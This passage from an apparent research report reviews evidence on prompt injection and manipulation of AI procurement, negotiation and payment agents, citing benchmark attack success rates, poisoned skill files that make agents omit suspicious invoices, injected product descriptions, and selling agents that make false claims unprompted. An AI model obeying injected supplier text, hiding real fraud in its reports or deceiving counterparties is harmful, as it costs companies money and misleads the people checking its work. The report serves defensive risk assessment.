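Hughes offers to review companies' agents for a fee and recommends a tool for limiting what agents spend. The better-documented reports come from companies that also sell security products. Sublime announced its protection against prompt injection in email on 21 October, saw the invoice campaign the next day and published a post about the campaign on 26 October. Tenable's article about the free trip ends with a link to the company's AI security product. Microsoft sells both email protection and assistants that may need protecting.

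A company that builds a detector for hidden instructions will find more of them, and it needs access to a great deal of real mail, which few independent researchers have. Its commercial interest is more likely to affect which examples it publishes, and how common or dangerous it makes them sound, than to lead it to invent attacks. A single striking email is good evidence that somebody tried an attack, but poor evidence that many companies face it.

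Statements that don't help sell a product deserve more weight. Wescott said he hadn't seen the padding succeed, and he and Bertiger estimated that the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines was less than 1% of what they saw. Microsoft searched for hidden instructions and reported finding mostly disguised loan offers. Darktrace, which also sells email security, acknowledged in May in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far.

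Even an email-security company with no commercial stake in the answer would have trouble measuring how often these attacks succeed. Its customers' agents never read the messages it blocks, and it probably doesn't recognise the ones it misses as attacks, so it has no reason to check what the agents did next. The companies that run the agents could search their logs for forwarded invoices or changed bank details, but they would have little to gain by disclosing any they found.

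## Experiments with hostile supplier documents

Researchers can measure how often a hostile invoice would work by writing one, giving it to a model many times and counting how often the model follows the injected instructions. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, this attack success rate ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the attacker's goal and how much practice the attacker has had.

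### Quotes, customs papers and four other tasks

The experiment closest to a purchasing department's work comes from Purdue University. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five language models turn industrial documents into the standard records that other software reads. The models extracted details from suppliers' quotes in the procurement task, and assigned tariff codes and restricted-substance warnings based on shipping manifests in the customs task. The other four tasks used product data sheets, chemical safety sheets, maintenance notes and inspectors' notes.

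The researchers then added text meant to do one of five things: replace part of the model's instructions, leave information out of the record, put a false fact in place of a true one, break the record's format, or reveal information that should have stayed out. They put this text either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, after the company's own instructions.

The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. The rate was 62.8% for procurement and 59.0% for customs, the lowest of the six tasks. Product records and quality-control reports tied for the highest, at 70.4%.

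Text in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, against 73.2% for text at the end of the prompt. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to purchasing, because a supplier normally controls only the document. The 73.2% figure could apply to an email that a company's software adds to the prompt after the instructions, or to an intruder who can change the prompt itself. Watson and colleagues suspect that models give more weight to the text that comes last, but they didn't test this.

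Attack success depended much more on the model than on the type of document. Attacks succeeded in 10.7% of trials with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 55.8% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rates for three small open models were 83.8% (Mistral 7B), 85.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89.7% (Qwen2.5 7B).

### Why a false fact works better than a false order

Attacks that tried to insert a false fact succeeded most often in all six tasks, with rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. Attacks that tried to replace the instructions succeeded 36% to 58% of the time. The difference is clearest in the two commercial models. The GPT-4o figure for leaving information out is inferred from the study's averages.

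| Aim of the injected text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Replace part of the instructions | 30% | 0% |
| Reveal information | 40% | 2% |
| Break the record's format | 46% | 1% |
| Leave information out | about 63% | 5% |
| Put in a false fact | 100% | 45% |

False facts accounted for about 85% of Claude's failures. A company that tested Claude only with attempts to replace its instructions would have concluded that it was immune.

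An order to disregard the company's instructions conflicts with them, and developers train models to notice such conflicts. A false fact creates no conflict because a model that is asked for the delivery time and records the wrong one has still done the job it was given. Watson and colleagues similarly suggest that a request to correct a detail looks like normal use.

Honest suppliers often correct their quotes. If a quote for the valves gives a delivery time of six weeks and a later note changes it to four, a good clerk records four. So some of the 45% may reflect behaviour the company would want when dealing with an honest supplier.

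A dishonest supplier can get a false delivery time into the record without prompt injection, by writing it in the quote. Injected text adds a danger when the employee who opens the document sees a different figure from the one in the record. It also matters when someone other than the supplier has altered the document, because the supplier's honesty then offers no protection.

Claude caught some blatant cases. In one procurement trial, injected text was meant to reduce a quoted price to one cent, but Claude kept the real total of $11,040 and noted the attempt in the record. In another, Claude warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning.

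Watson and colleagues recommend checking the output against several independent sources, which is the idea behind the three-way match. This should work for a price or a quantity, which also appears in the purchase order. It is harder for a valve's pressure rating or a chemical's hazard class, where the supplier's document may be the company's only source.

Models may also accept extra work that fits the task. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth hidden from anyone looking at the page. Both noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem. One quiz can't show how often this happens, and solving an extra equation does no harm. But a company can't assume that an agent will stop when it notices something suspicious.

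Attacks succeeded less often in another benchmark, so the 45% may not be typical. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with an agent's task without openly overriding its instructions. Without defences, they succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% against the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1, and the rates for three other models fell in between. Sonnet 4.5 is older than the Claude model in the Purdue study, so model improvements can't explain its much lower rate. The attacks and scoring probably differ between the two studies, and tampering with a task covers more than supplying a false fact.

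### What the 65% depends on

Three of the five models in the Purdue study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time on average against these three, and 33% against the other two. With a different choice of models, the same documents could have produced an overall success rate of 20% or 80%. The results for small models still matter to some companies, which might run one on their own computers to save money or keep suppliers' prices private.

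The 3,000 trials used 30 synthetic documents. Each of the five models wrote one per task from a template, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Real quotes are longer and messier, which might make injected text harder for a model to pick out as foreign or might dilute its effect, and the experiment can't show which. The models also had no tools and only wrote records, so any harm would have come later, when a person or a program relied on those records.

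A program scored the attacks by searching the outputs for known markers, such as a phrase the injected text was meant to produce. This makes it practical to score thousands of trials, but some of the scores can be wrong. Claude's note about the one-cent price contained that price, so a search for it anywhere in the record would count a failed attack as a success. Missing information is also ambiguous, because a small model may omit a field by mistake or because of an injected instruction. The study includes 150 trials without an attack, which could show how often small models omit fields by mistake, but Watson and colleagues didn't assess whether those outputs were correct.

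The reported total of 3,000 trials doesn't match the description of the experiment. Thirty documents, five models, two positions for the text, five aims and three versions of each attack would make 4,500. Two versions of each attack would give exactly 3,000, so the researchers may have dropped one version or described the design wrongly. The averages by task, by model and by position all come to 65.1%, which suggests that any missing trials were spread evenly across all three.

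The study also calls its Claude model "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in the list of models but "Claude Sonnet 5" in the results. These are different models, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. If the researchers tested Sonnet 4.6, the 10.7% may overstate the risk with Sonnet 5. The ranking of the five models wouldn't change, but it is unclear which Claude model produced the study's most important number, the 45% for false facts.

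### False notes that excuse a bank-detail mismatch

Deceptive text can also reach an agent through its own reference files. Companies can extend agents with "skills", packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of work. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tampered with skills and the files around them in 155 test cases, all with harmless user requests.

In one case, the user asks the agent to compare a set of invoices with a supplier list and purchase orders, and to report the suspicious ones. Some invoices have bank account numbers that don't match the supplier list. False reference notes describe these mismatches as the harmless result of a bank change that somebody has already reviewed. When the attack succeeds, the agent produces a plausible fraud report that omits at least one invoice with a real mismatch.

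The omission could help a criminal commit mandate fraud, because someone who sees no warning in the report may assume the new account is genuine and change the supplier master file.

The attacker needs a way to change the skill or the agent's reference files, for example by publishing a skill that companies download. A supplier couldn't carry out this attack just by sending an invoice. The attack is more like the poisoned M.E.Doc update, and a single popular skill could reach many companies at once.

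The published results group cases by type, so they don't include a success rate for the invoice case alone. It belongs to a group of 25 cases about misplaced trust in context, which had the highest average success rate of the benchmark's six groups, at 58.7%. Its rate ranged from 32% to 84% across systems. Attacks that interfered with the programs an agent runs had the lowest average, at 19.2%. Jin and colleagues suggest that current agents are more cautious about running software than about accepting the contents of a note. This fits the Purdue result, in which false facts worked much better than false orders.

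Across all 155 cases, the rate ranged from 15.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 50.3% for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 in Codex. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1's rate was 33.5%. A model's result therefore depends partly on the software that runs it, and a purchasing firm that moves its agent to a new platform would need to test it again. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of the same type of attack, found success rates of up to 80% with leading models.

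The automated scoring in SkillSafetyBench seems fairly reliable. A second AI that wasn't shown the original verdicts agreed with them in 93–94% of cases for three of the systems. When the researchers ran one system three times on the same 60 cases, the attacks succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times. Gaps of a few percentage points between systems could therefore be due to chance, especially within a group of 25 cases, where one case changes the rate by four points.

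An agent can obey an attacker and still finish its work. The attack succeeded in 23 of the 66 runs in which GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, similarly reports that GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and often carried out injected instructions in files as if they were necessary steps in the job. A manager who checks that the fraud report arrived on time and in the right format would learn little about whether someone had tampered with it.

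### Invoices that a person and a model read differently

A picture can mislead a model without containing any instruction. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images of 1,000 real invoice-related documents, then asked two document-reading models questions about them. The changes were meant to make the models give wrong answers that the researchers had chosen in advance, though a person would still read the correct answers on the page.

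When the researchers could alter the whole page, the attack worked almost every time on a model called Pix2Struct and just under 80% of the time on one called Donut. When they could alter only a small patch in one corner, the success rate stayed close to 100% for Pix2Struct but fell below 20% for Donut. Controlling several answers on one page was harder, and with two questions the success rate for Donut was already close to zero. However, a criminal might need to control only one answer, such as the total or the account number.

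Training a model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't help against this attack, because the page contains no instructions. The usual checks against the purchase order and the supplier master file should still work. A clerk would also see the difference by comparing the record with the invoice, but not by looking at the record alone.

These results are weak evidence about the models in current purchasing agents. Donut dates from 2022 and Pix2Struct from 2023, and both are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 300 million parameters. They also read these invoices poorly before anyone tampered with them. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the correct answers, Pix2Struct scored 51 and Donut 41.

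The attackers in the experiment had full access to each model's inner workings and knew exactly which question it would be asked. A supplier attacking a commercial model would have neither advantage, and Pintore and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. They left it to later research to test attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect. A company that uses a freely downloadable model without changing it is closest to the situation they tested, since an attacker can download the same model.

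The chosen answers were phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later", not amounts of money. The researchers expect the method would also work with an invented amount, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

### Newer models and better-trained attackers

Vendors' tests of newer models often give much lower attack success rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October figure from OpenAI for how well GPT-6 Sol resisted indirect prompt injection. If 97.13% means that 2.87% of attempts succeeded, and if attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 hostile documents would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. Still, a low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can send more invoices at almost no cost.

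Test results can depend heavily on the attacker, as they did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a firm that probes AI systems for weaknesses, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model.

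In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Opus 5 and three other models doing programming work. An automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The last column shows results with an added safeguard that inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them. All the figures are for models that reason before they answer.

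| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 looked safer than either version of Fable against the earlier attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded against it more often than against any of the other three models. A buyer who relied only on the earlier attacker's results could therefore have chosen badly. These results support Anthropic's warning that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

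However, the stronger attacker is unrealistic because it practised on the same 40 scenarios that determined its score. Someone who emails an invoice usually doesn't know which model will read it or what instructions the company has given the model, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Anthropic treats the test as a stress test, not an estimate of real-world risk.

Attacks succeeded far less often in other kinds of work. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In 110 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack worked against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the testers had developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so this result doesn't show how the newer models would do against someone who had developed attacks against them.

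The customer may also get an answer from a different model than the one they chose. In the harder programming test, Anthropic's software passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, because a filter had flagged them as possibly related to cyberattacks. Attacks succeeded only on requests passed to Opus 4.8, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Invoices should trigger that filter less often than programming tasks, but a company testing a purchasing agent would need to know which model handled each document.

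Comparisons between vendors are even harder. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also used Gray Swan's attacker, cautions that the attacker had trained against Claude models. It may therefore be better at attacking Claude than at attacking rival models. In *INFUSE*, an AI judge found that attacks had compromised 19.6% of runs on average but only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *INFUSE* warns against reading this as a sign of resistance, because the low figure came from a spending limit that cut Sonnet's runs short.

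*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests leading models on long office tasks, which should resemble purchasing more than programming tasks do. It reports successful attacks on models from every major provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models. PromptArmor advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates as an advantage over other tests, so it is more useful for finding out whether an attack on a given model is possible than for estimating how often an ordinary hostile invoice would work.

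## Experiments with agents that buy, negotiate and pay

An agent that ignores every hostile instruction can still lose its company money by picking the wrong supplier, agreeing to too high a price, or paying a bill larger than the quote. Researchers have measured such mistakes in simulated markets, and some happened even when no seller was trying to cheat.

### Choosing a seller

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, set up a market in which 100 customer agents ordered from 300 business agents. All the data were invented. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a home contractor. Each needed one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay.

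The score for each purchase was

customer's gain = value × fit − price

where "fit" is 1 if the order includes everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who gets it for $9 with the outdoor seating gains $11. A customer who pays $9 for the same meal without the seating loses $9, because a partly suitable order counts as worthless. That is harsh for a restaurant, but about right for a valve that doesn't fit the pipe.

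With honest sellers, the commercial models did better than picking at random among businesses with the right items or picking the cheapest of them without checking the extra features. They did even better when they received the three best matches instead of having to search.

The agents did worse with longer lists of search results. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. A purchasing department that keeps a short list of approved suppliers would avoid some of this problem.

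The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, at rates of 60% to 100% depending on the model and the market. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, gives 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages in that comparison are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices. A sample of that size is enough to establish a strong preference for the first offer, but the difference between 93% and 87% could come from a single purchase.

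It is less clear how much the habit hurt customers. If the offers in this test were identical, as the three businesses were in a related test of whether agents prefer the business at the top of a list, a customer would have gained nothing by waiting for the second offer.

For ordinary purchases, companies can already avoid this problem by setting a deadline for quotes and opening them together. Software could withhold the quotes from the agent until the deadline. Booking a truck at short notice allows less time, and a thief posing as a carrier can reply as quickly as an honest one. If many brokers' agents took the first acceptable reply, loads could also become concentrated among a few fast carriers.

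### Sellers that exaggerate

Bansal and colleagues then gave some businesses deceptive descriptions. Three kinds used ordinary persuasion: invented awards, false claims of popularity, and scare stories about competitors. Two more kinds contained injected instructions, one more aggressive than the other.

| Customer's model | Effect of persuasion | Effect of injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
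| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Some, from the aggressive version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the deceptive business | Often all payments went to it |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false awards and popularity claims | Often all payments went to it |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, paid the deceptive businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. A test that counts only successful attacks would make such an agent look safe.

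The agents in this market could not confirm an award or certificate with its issuer, as a purchasing department can. They had to judge each business by its own description and messages.

Selling agents may also make false claims without being told to. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had access to its own true abilities, costs and timetable, but the client agent received only what the bidders wrote. When the instructions didn't mention deception and each bidder made one proposal, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one false claim, depending on the model.

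GPT-4o judged what counted as deceptive, so the rates depend partly on where it drew the line between a boast and a lie, although it agreed closely with human reviewers. A supplier's agent that promises valves in four weeks when the factory needs six weeks would probably count as deceptive under any reasonable definition.

Neither experiment lets customers learn over many purchases which sellers keep their promises. In a newer simulation, *BazaarBench* (2026), 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. It records each item's owner and condition, so researchers can link a failure to the sales it affected. Repeated trade is closer to a company's relationship with its suppliers, though trading second-hand goods otherwise has little in common with industrial contracting.

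### Haggling over the price

Stronger models still bargained badly in a 2026 follow-up, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*. A buyer's agent negotiated with one seller over one product. Each side had a private limit, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the two limits the buyer kept:

buyer's score = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose a factory would pay up to $54 for a valve and the supplier would accept $46. A price of $50 scores 0.5, and a price of $53 scores about 0.13.

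Almost all the negotiations ended in a deal, but the buyers' scores were at or near zero for every model. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually made sensible moves, such as making a counteroffer before conceding, but still got poor prices about 90% of the time. Explicit instructions to advocate for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12.

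If a purchasing agent behaved this way, its spending limit would in effect become the price. The three-way match wouldn't catch the overpayment, because the high price would already be in the purchase order.

The set-up may have favoured the sellers, though. They always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit. The seller was also always Gemini 3 Flash, which did very well as a seller and very badly as a buyer, so a general inability to bargain can't explain its poor results as a buyer. The buyers may have treated getting below their limit as success, or the high opening price may have influenced them.

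Liang and Xu found a much more even split in supplier bargaining. When nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of itself, buyers kept 53.5% of the combined gain on average. Their experiment is the closest to a company purchase, because the two sides had to agree on a quantity as well as a payment, and the buyer didn't know exactly how many units it could resell.

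Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. The profits were

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

Only the buyer knew whether demand averaged 40 or 80 units. The standard deviation was 10 in either case. Suppose average demand is 40 and the buyer orders 40 units for $2,300. If every unit sold, the buyer would make a $100 profit. But demand falls below 40 about half the time, and the buyer can't sell more than 40 when demand is higher, so expected sales are only about 36 units and the expected loss is about $140.

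Some agents accepted loss-making deals despite instructions to reject them. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the weakest model from each company agreed to a contract with an expected loss for one side 19.2% of the time on average. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

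A few lines of ordinary code could catch these errors by calculating the profit before the company accepts a contract. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models but left it out of the experiment to study how the models behave without help. The check would be harder for a real company, which might not know its expected sales as precisely as the buyers in the experiment did.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with an equilibrium, in which each side follows its best strategy given what it knows and what it can infer from the other side's offers. The two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average at the equilibrium, while the agents took 2.98. The agents still reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible combined gain. The extra rounds would matter little if each took seconds, but more if a person had to approve every offer.

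The choice of model also affected how buyers and sellers split the gain. When both sides used the same model, buyers kept an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The high Alibaba figure seems partly due to weak selling, since Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the strongest OpenAI and Google models.

Agents in a hurry also got worse deals. Both agents knew how much delay would cost each side, and buyers kept 71% when the seller was in a hurry but only 40% when the buyer was. A company that tells its agent to close a deal quickly may therefore pay more, especially if the supplier finds out about the deadline.

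### Strange arguments

The follow-up's negotiations also included sellers that tried to manipulate the buyer. Microsoft found that the buyers scored about as low against them as against ordinary sellers, so the scores had little room to fall.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation in a game where a buyer and a seller traded coffee beans. The researchers gave the buyer about 30,000 strange arguments, such as made-up legal or technical limits on what it could pay. A seller took a loss if it accepted less than a bean was worth to it. GPT-5 sellers took a loss in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers in 0.2%, and sellers using the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. In 1,000 games between two GPT-5 agents without these arguments, neither side took a loss.

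The losing agents were sellers, so these rates apply more directly to a company's sales agent than to its purchasing agent. For the two stronger models, the arguments failed more than 99% of the time, though repeated attempts take little effort. Huang and colleagues also mention a real case where journalists from The Wall Street Journal used false stories and forged documents to talk an AI vending-machine operator into giving away snacks and accepting loss-making deals.

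### Taking the price out of the model

Nguyen and colleagues compared their freight-pricing formula, which does not use the carrier's messages as an input, with a language model that set prices itself. The results give some idea of what a broker gains and loses by using the formula.

The language model was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that often sent every payment to the deceptive business in the Magentic market. It received the same price limits as the formula and tried to get a low rate. It reached agreement in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

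The formula got better prices when it did reach a deal. For a load with a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,400, its average savings work out to a rate of about $1,986, compared with $2,015 for the language model. The formula also never lowered an offer it had already made. The language model did so an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, which a real carrier might take as bad faith.

Part of the $29 difference may come from the deals the formula failed to make. It reached deals with only 4% of the most stubborn simulated carriers, while the language model reached deals with 33%. Such carriers tend to charge more, and the average savings include only completed deals. A broker that must move a load today might prefer an expensive truck to none, so the formula's higher average savings aren't necessarily better for the business.

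The loads were synthetic, and the two sides negotiated only the rate. Real agreements also cover terms such as pickup times and charges for keeping a driver waiting. Two of the three researchers work for a freight brokerage group, so they have experience of the business and an interest in a cheap system that can handle thousands of negotiations at once.

In another test, language models played the carriers, but the formula's side sent template messages without using a language model. The test therefore didn't measure how often a translating model would misread a carrier's price. A misreading could be costly even with a perfect formula, for example if the model reported a carrier's demand for $2,900 as an acceptance of $1,900.

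### Paying the right company too much

A buyer can be overcharged even when the order lists a fair price. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested whether software could detect fraud in payments that agents make without a person's approval. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, and the main detectors tested were their own.

One study simulated the traffic of agents that buy small online services, using price and payment data from a real system. It tested whether detectors could find 20 kinds of fraud in sessions, each a series of one agent's actions. In six of the 20 kinds, the seller's identity was genuine.

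| Group | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Broken payment rules | False identity 100%, reused payment identifier 96%, spending over the limit 90%, too many payments too quickly 11%, substituted payee 6%, purchase outside the agent's field 3% |
| Evasion by small steps | Steadily rising amounts 89%, payments split to stay under a limit 53%, disguised services 6%, rotating payees 0% |
| A genuine seller takes too much | Provoked repeat payments 100%, fees added in stages 43%, unfair price differences between customers 6%, cheaper service at full price 4%, overcharging 3%, invented fee 0% |
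| The agent's own conduct or set-up | Planning to evade controls 72%, actions that contradict its stated purpose 59%, obeying injected text 38%, altered tool description 35% |

The detectors also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. At that false-positive rate, a company with 5,000 invoices a month would get about 325 false alarms a month. For eight of the 20 kinds of fraud, the detectors flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than honest ones. One of the eight, the cheaper service sold at full price, was a control that Srivastava and Paul expected no detector to catch.

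An identity check can't detect an overcharge because the seller is who it claims to be. Suppose the valve supplier quotes $50 and bills $65. The email comes from the supplier's real address, the bank account matches the supplier master file, and the valves arrive. Someone has to compare the bill with the agreed price to find the overcharge.

The detectors compared prices, but honest prices also varied a lot. Nearly 15% of honest purchases cost at least 15% more than the quote, and almost 5% cost at least 45% more. The fraudulent sellers added 15% to 70% to the quote. To limit false alarms, Srivastava and Paul's method allowed increases of up to 45%.

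That tolerance doesn't fully explain why the detectors caught only 3% of overcharging. If the overcharges had been spread evenly between 15% and 70%, nearly half would have exceeded 45%. Most overcharges may have been near the bottom of the range, or a high price alone may not have triggered a flag.

A company that issues purchase orders is much better protected, because its three-way match should catch the $65 bill. Srivastava and Paul similarly expect overcharging to be easier to detect in a checkout system that ties the quote to the order. But the match won't reveal that the supplier charges other customers $40, so the company needs a price from outside the transaction to find that out.

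The 6% detection rate for substituted payees is more worrying for accounts payable, because a substituted payee is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a changed bank account. A company can compare the account on an invoice with the one in the supplier master file, and this check should work unless the criminal has already had the file changed.

Accidents may cost more than fraud in a system like this. In the simulated traffic, 20.3% of payments failed, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries resulted in a double payment. At those rates, about 9% of all payments would be accidentally duplicated. The detectors caught 99% of these losses but couldn't distinguish them from cases in which a seller had deliberately provoked a second payment.

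The individual detection rates are rough because each kind of fraud had only 23 to 46 sessions, and the margin of error is as large as 19 percentage points. The 3% for overcharging is one session out of 36. The 11% for payments made too quickly isn't clearly better than chance either, so the count of eight out of 20 could easily be nine.

The underlying payments also differ greatly from business invoices. The median payment was $0.007, far less than the cost of having a person check it, and nobody could reverse a completed payment. A company that buys valves for $47,500 can afford much more checking and has more time to do it. Six agents made all the real payments in the data, and one of them made 81.6%.

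Srivastava and Paul's poor results for their own detectors are more believable because they had little commercial reason to publish them. They had more to gain from the finding that garak, NVIDIA's free tool for testing AI security, caught none of the frauds in the table's last group. They used the parts of garak that look for attempts to remove a model's restrictions. Garak caught the one such attempt they included as a check, but it was not built to recognise payment fraud.

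### A valid signature on a bad choice

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove that a user authorised what an agent bought. The user signs three electronic documents, called mandates: one for the request, one for the contents and price of the basket, and one for the payment. If a seller changes the amount afterwards, the signature becomes invalid, which should stop some overcharging. The signatures don't prove that the agent had good reasons for choosing the product.

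In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system that followed the protocol and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, then asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a merchant's product description contained injected text, the system ranked that product first in all ten attempts, and in six of them the choice clearly went against what the user wanted. In ten attempts without injected text, it never ranked an unsuitable product first, but the protocol's signatures would have been valid in both cases.

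In a second attack, a dishonest user asked for other customers' data and got it in two of ten attempts. The protocol's signatures don't cover the decision to release data. As with Tenable's imitation travel agent, the model partly controlled who could see which records, which ordinary access controls can do more reliably.

This was a small test, with one model and one shopping request. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%. The protocol was also new. *SoK*, a survey of agent payment security (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

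Debi and colleagues measured only whether the product came first in the ranking. The user still had to approve the basket. A shopper who wanted another brand would probably notice the switch, but a manager approving an order for 1,000 valves might not, because a purchase order normally shows the chosen supplier and not the ones the agent rejected. The approval record in the ERP system would prove that the manager agreed to the order, but the company would also need to keep the other quotes to check the choice of supplier.

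## Simulated supply chains run by AI agents

A bad purchase can affect companies that had no part in it, because each company's orders are its supplier's demand. Researchers have studied how these effects spread by having language models run every company in a small simulated supply chain. The simulations mostly measure ordinary bad judgement, not attacks, but they give some idea of how far the effects of a wrong order could reach.

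### How a small change in demand grows

Suppose customers buy 100 valves a week from a retailer, which buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a factory. Each company wants its stock, including goods on the way, to equal two weeks of orders, and assumes that future weekly orders will match the latest week's. Then customers start buying 110 a week.

| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
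| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 370 | 0 |

After a single 10% rise in customer purchases, the retailer orders 110 valves in week 1 to replace what it sold, plus 20 because its stock target has risen from 200 to 220. The wholesaler's target rises by 60, so it orders 190, and by the same rule the factory makes 370. A week later the retailer's order drops to 110, and the factory has so much stock that it makes nothing.

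This growth in the swings is the bullwhip effect. A common way to measure it is

bullwhip ratio = variance of a company's orders / variance of customer demand

A ratio above 1 means that the company's orders swing more than its final customers' purchases.

The companies in the example count the goods already on the way when they order, but people often don't. Suppose the retailer is 20 valves short and delivery takes three weeks. If it looks only at the shelf, it orders 20 extra valves each week until the first delivery arrives, for a total of 60 when it needed 20. The wholesaler may mistake three large orders in a row for lasting growth in demand.

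Researchers study this mistake with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They pay for unsold stock and late deliveries, and they can't talk to each other. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports that in a 1989 experiment by John Sterman, the average player counted only 34% of the goods they had already ordered. In a 2006 experiment, researchers told players how demand varied and removed other causes of the bullwhip effect, such as changing prices, but the effect remained.

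### Whether AI agents amplify orders

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had two DeepSeek and two OpenAI models play the Beer Game, with 32 games of 20 rounds for each line-up. Customers bought a random number of units each round, from zero to eight. With all four models, orders became more variable from the retailer up to the manufacturer, and the agents gave too little weight to goods on order, as people do.

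The study describes the agents as much steadier than people, but the size of the difference depends on whether one compares means or medians. The mean order variance was 29 to 58 for the AI teams, against 1,148 and 8,434 in two human studies. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the AI teams and 20 to 31 for people. A typical AI team was only somewhat steadier than a typical human one, and the agents' advantage came mainly from avoiding the extreme swings in orders that occurred in occasional human games.

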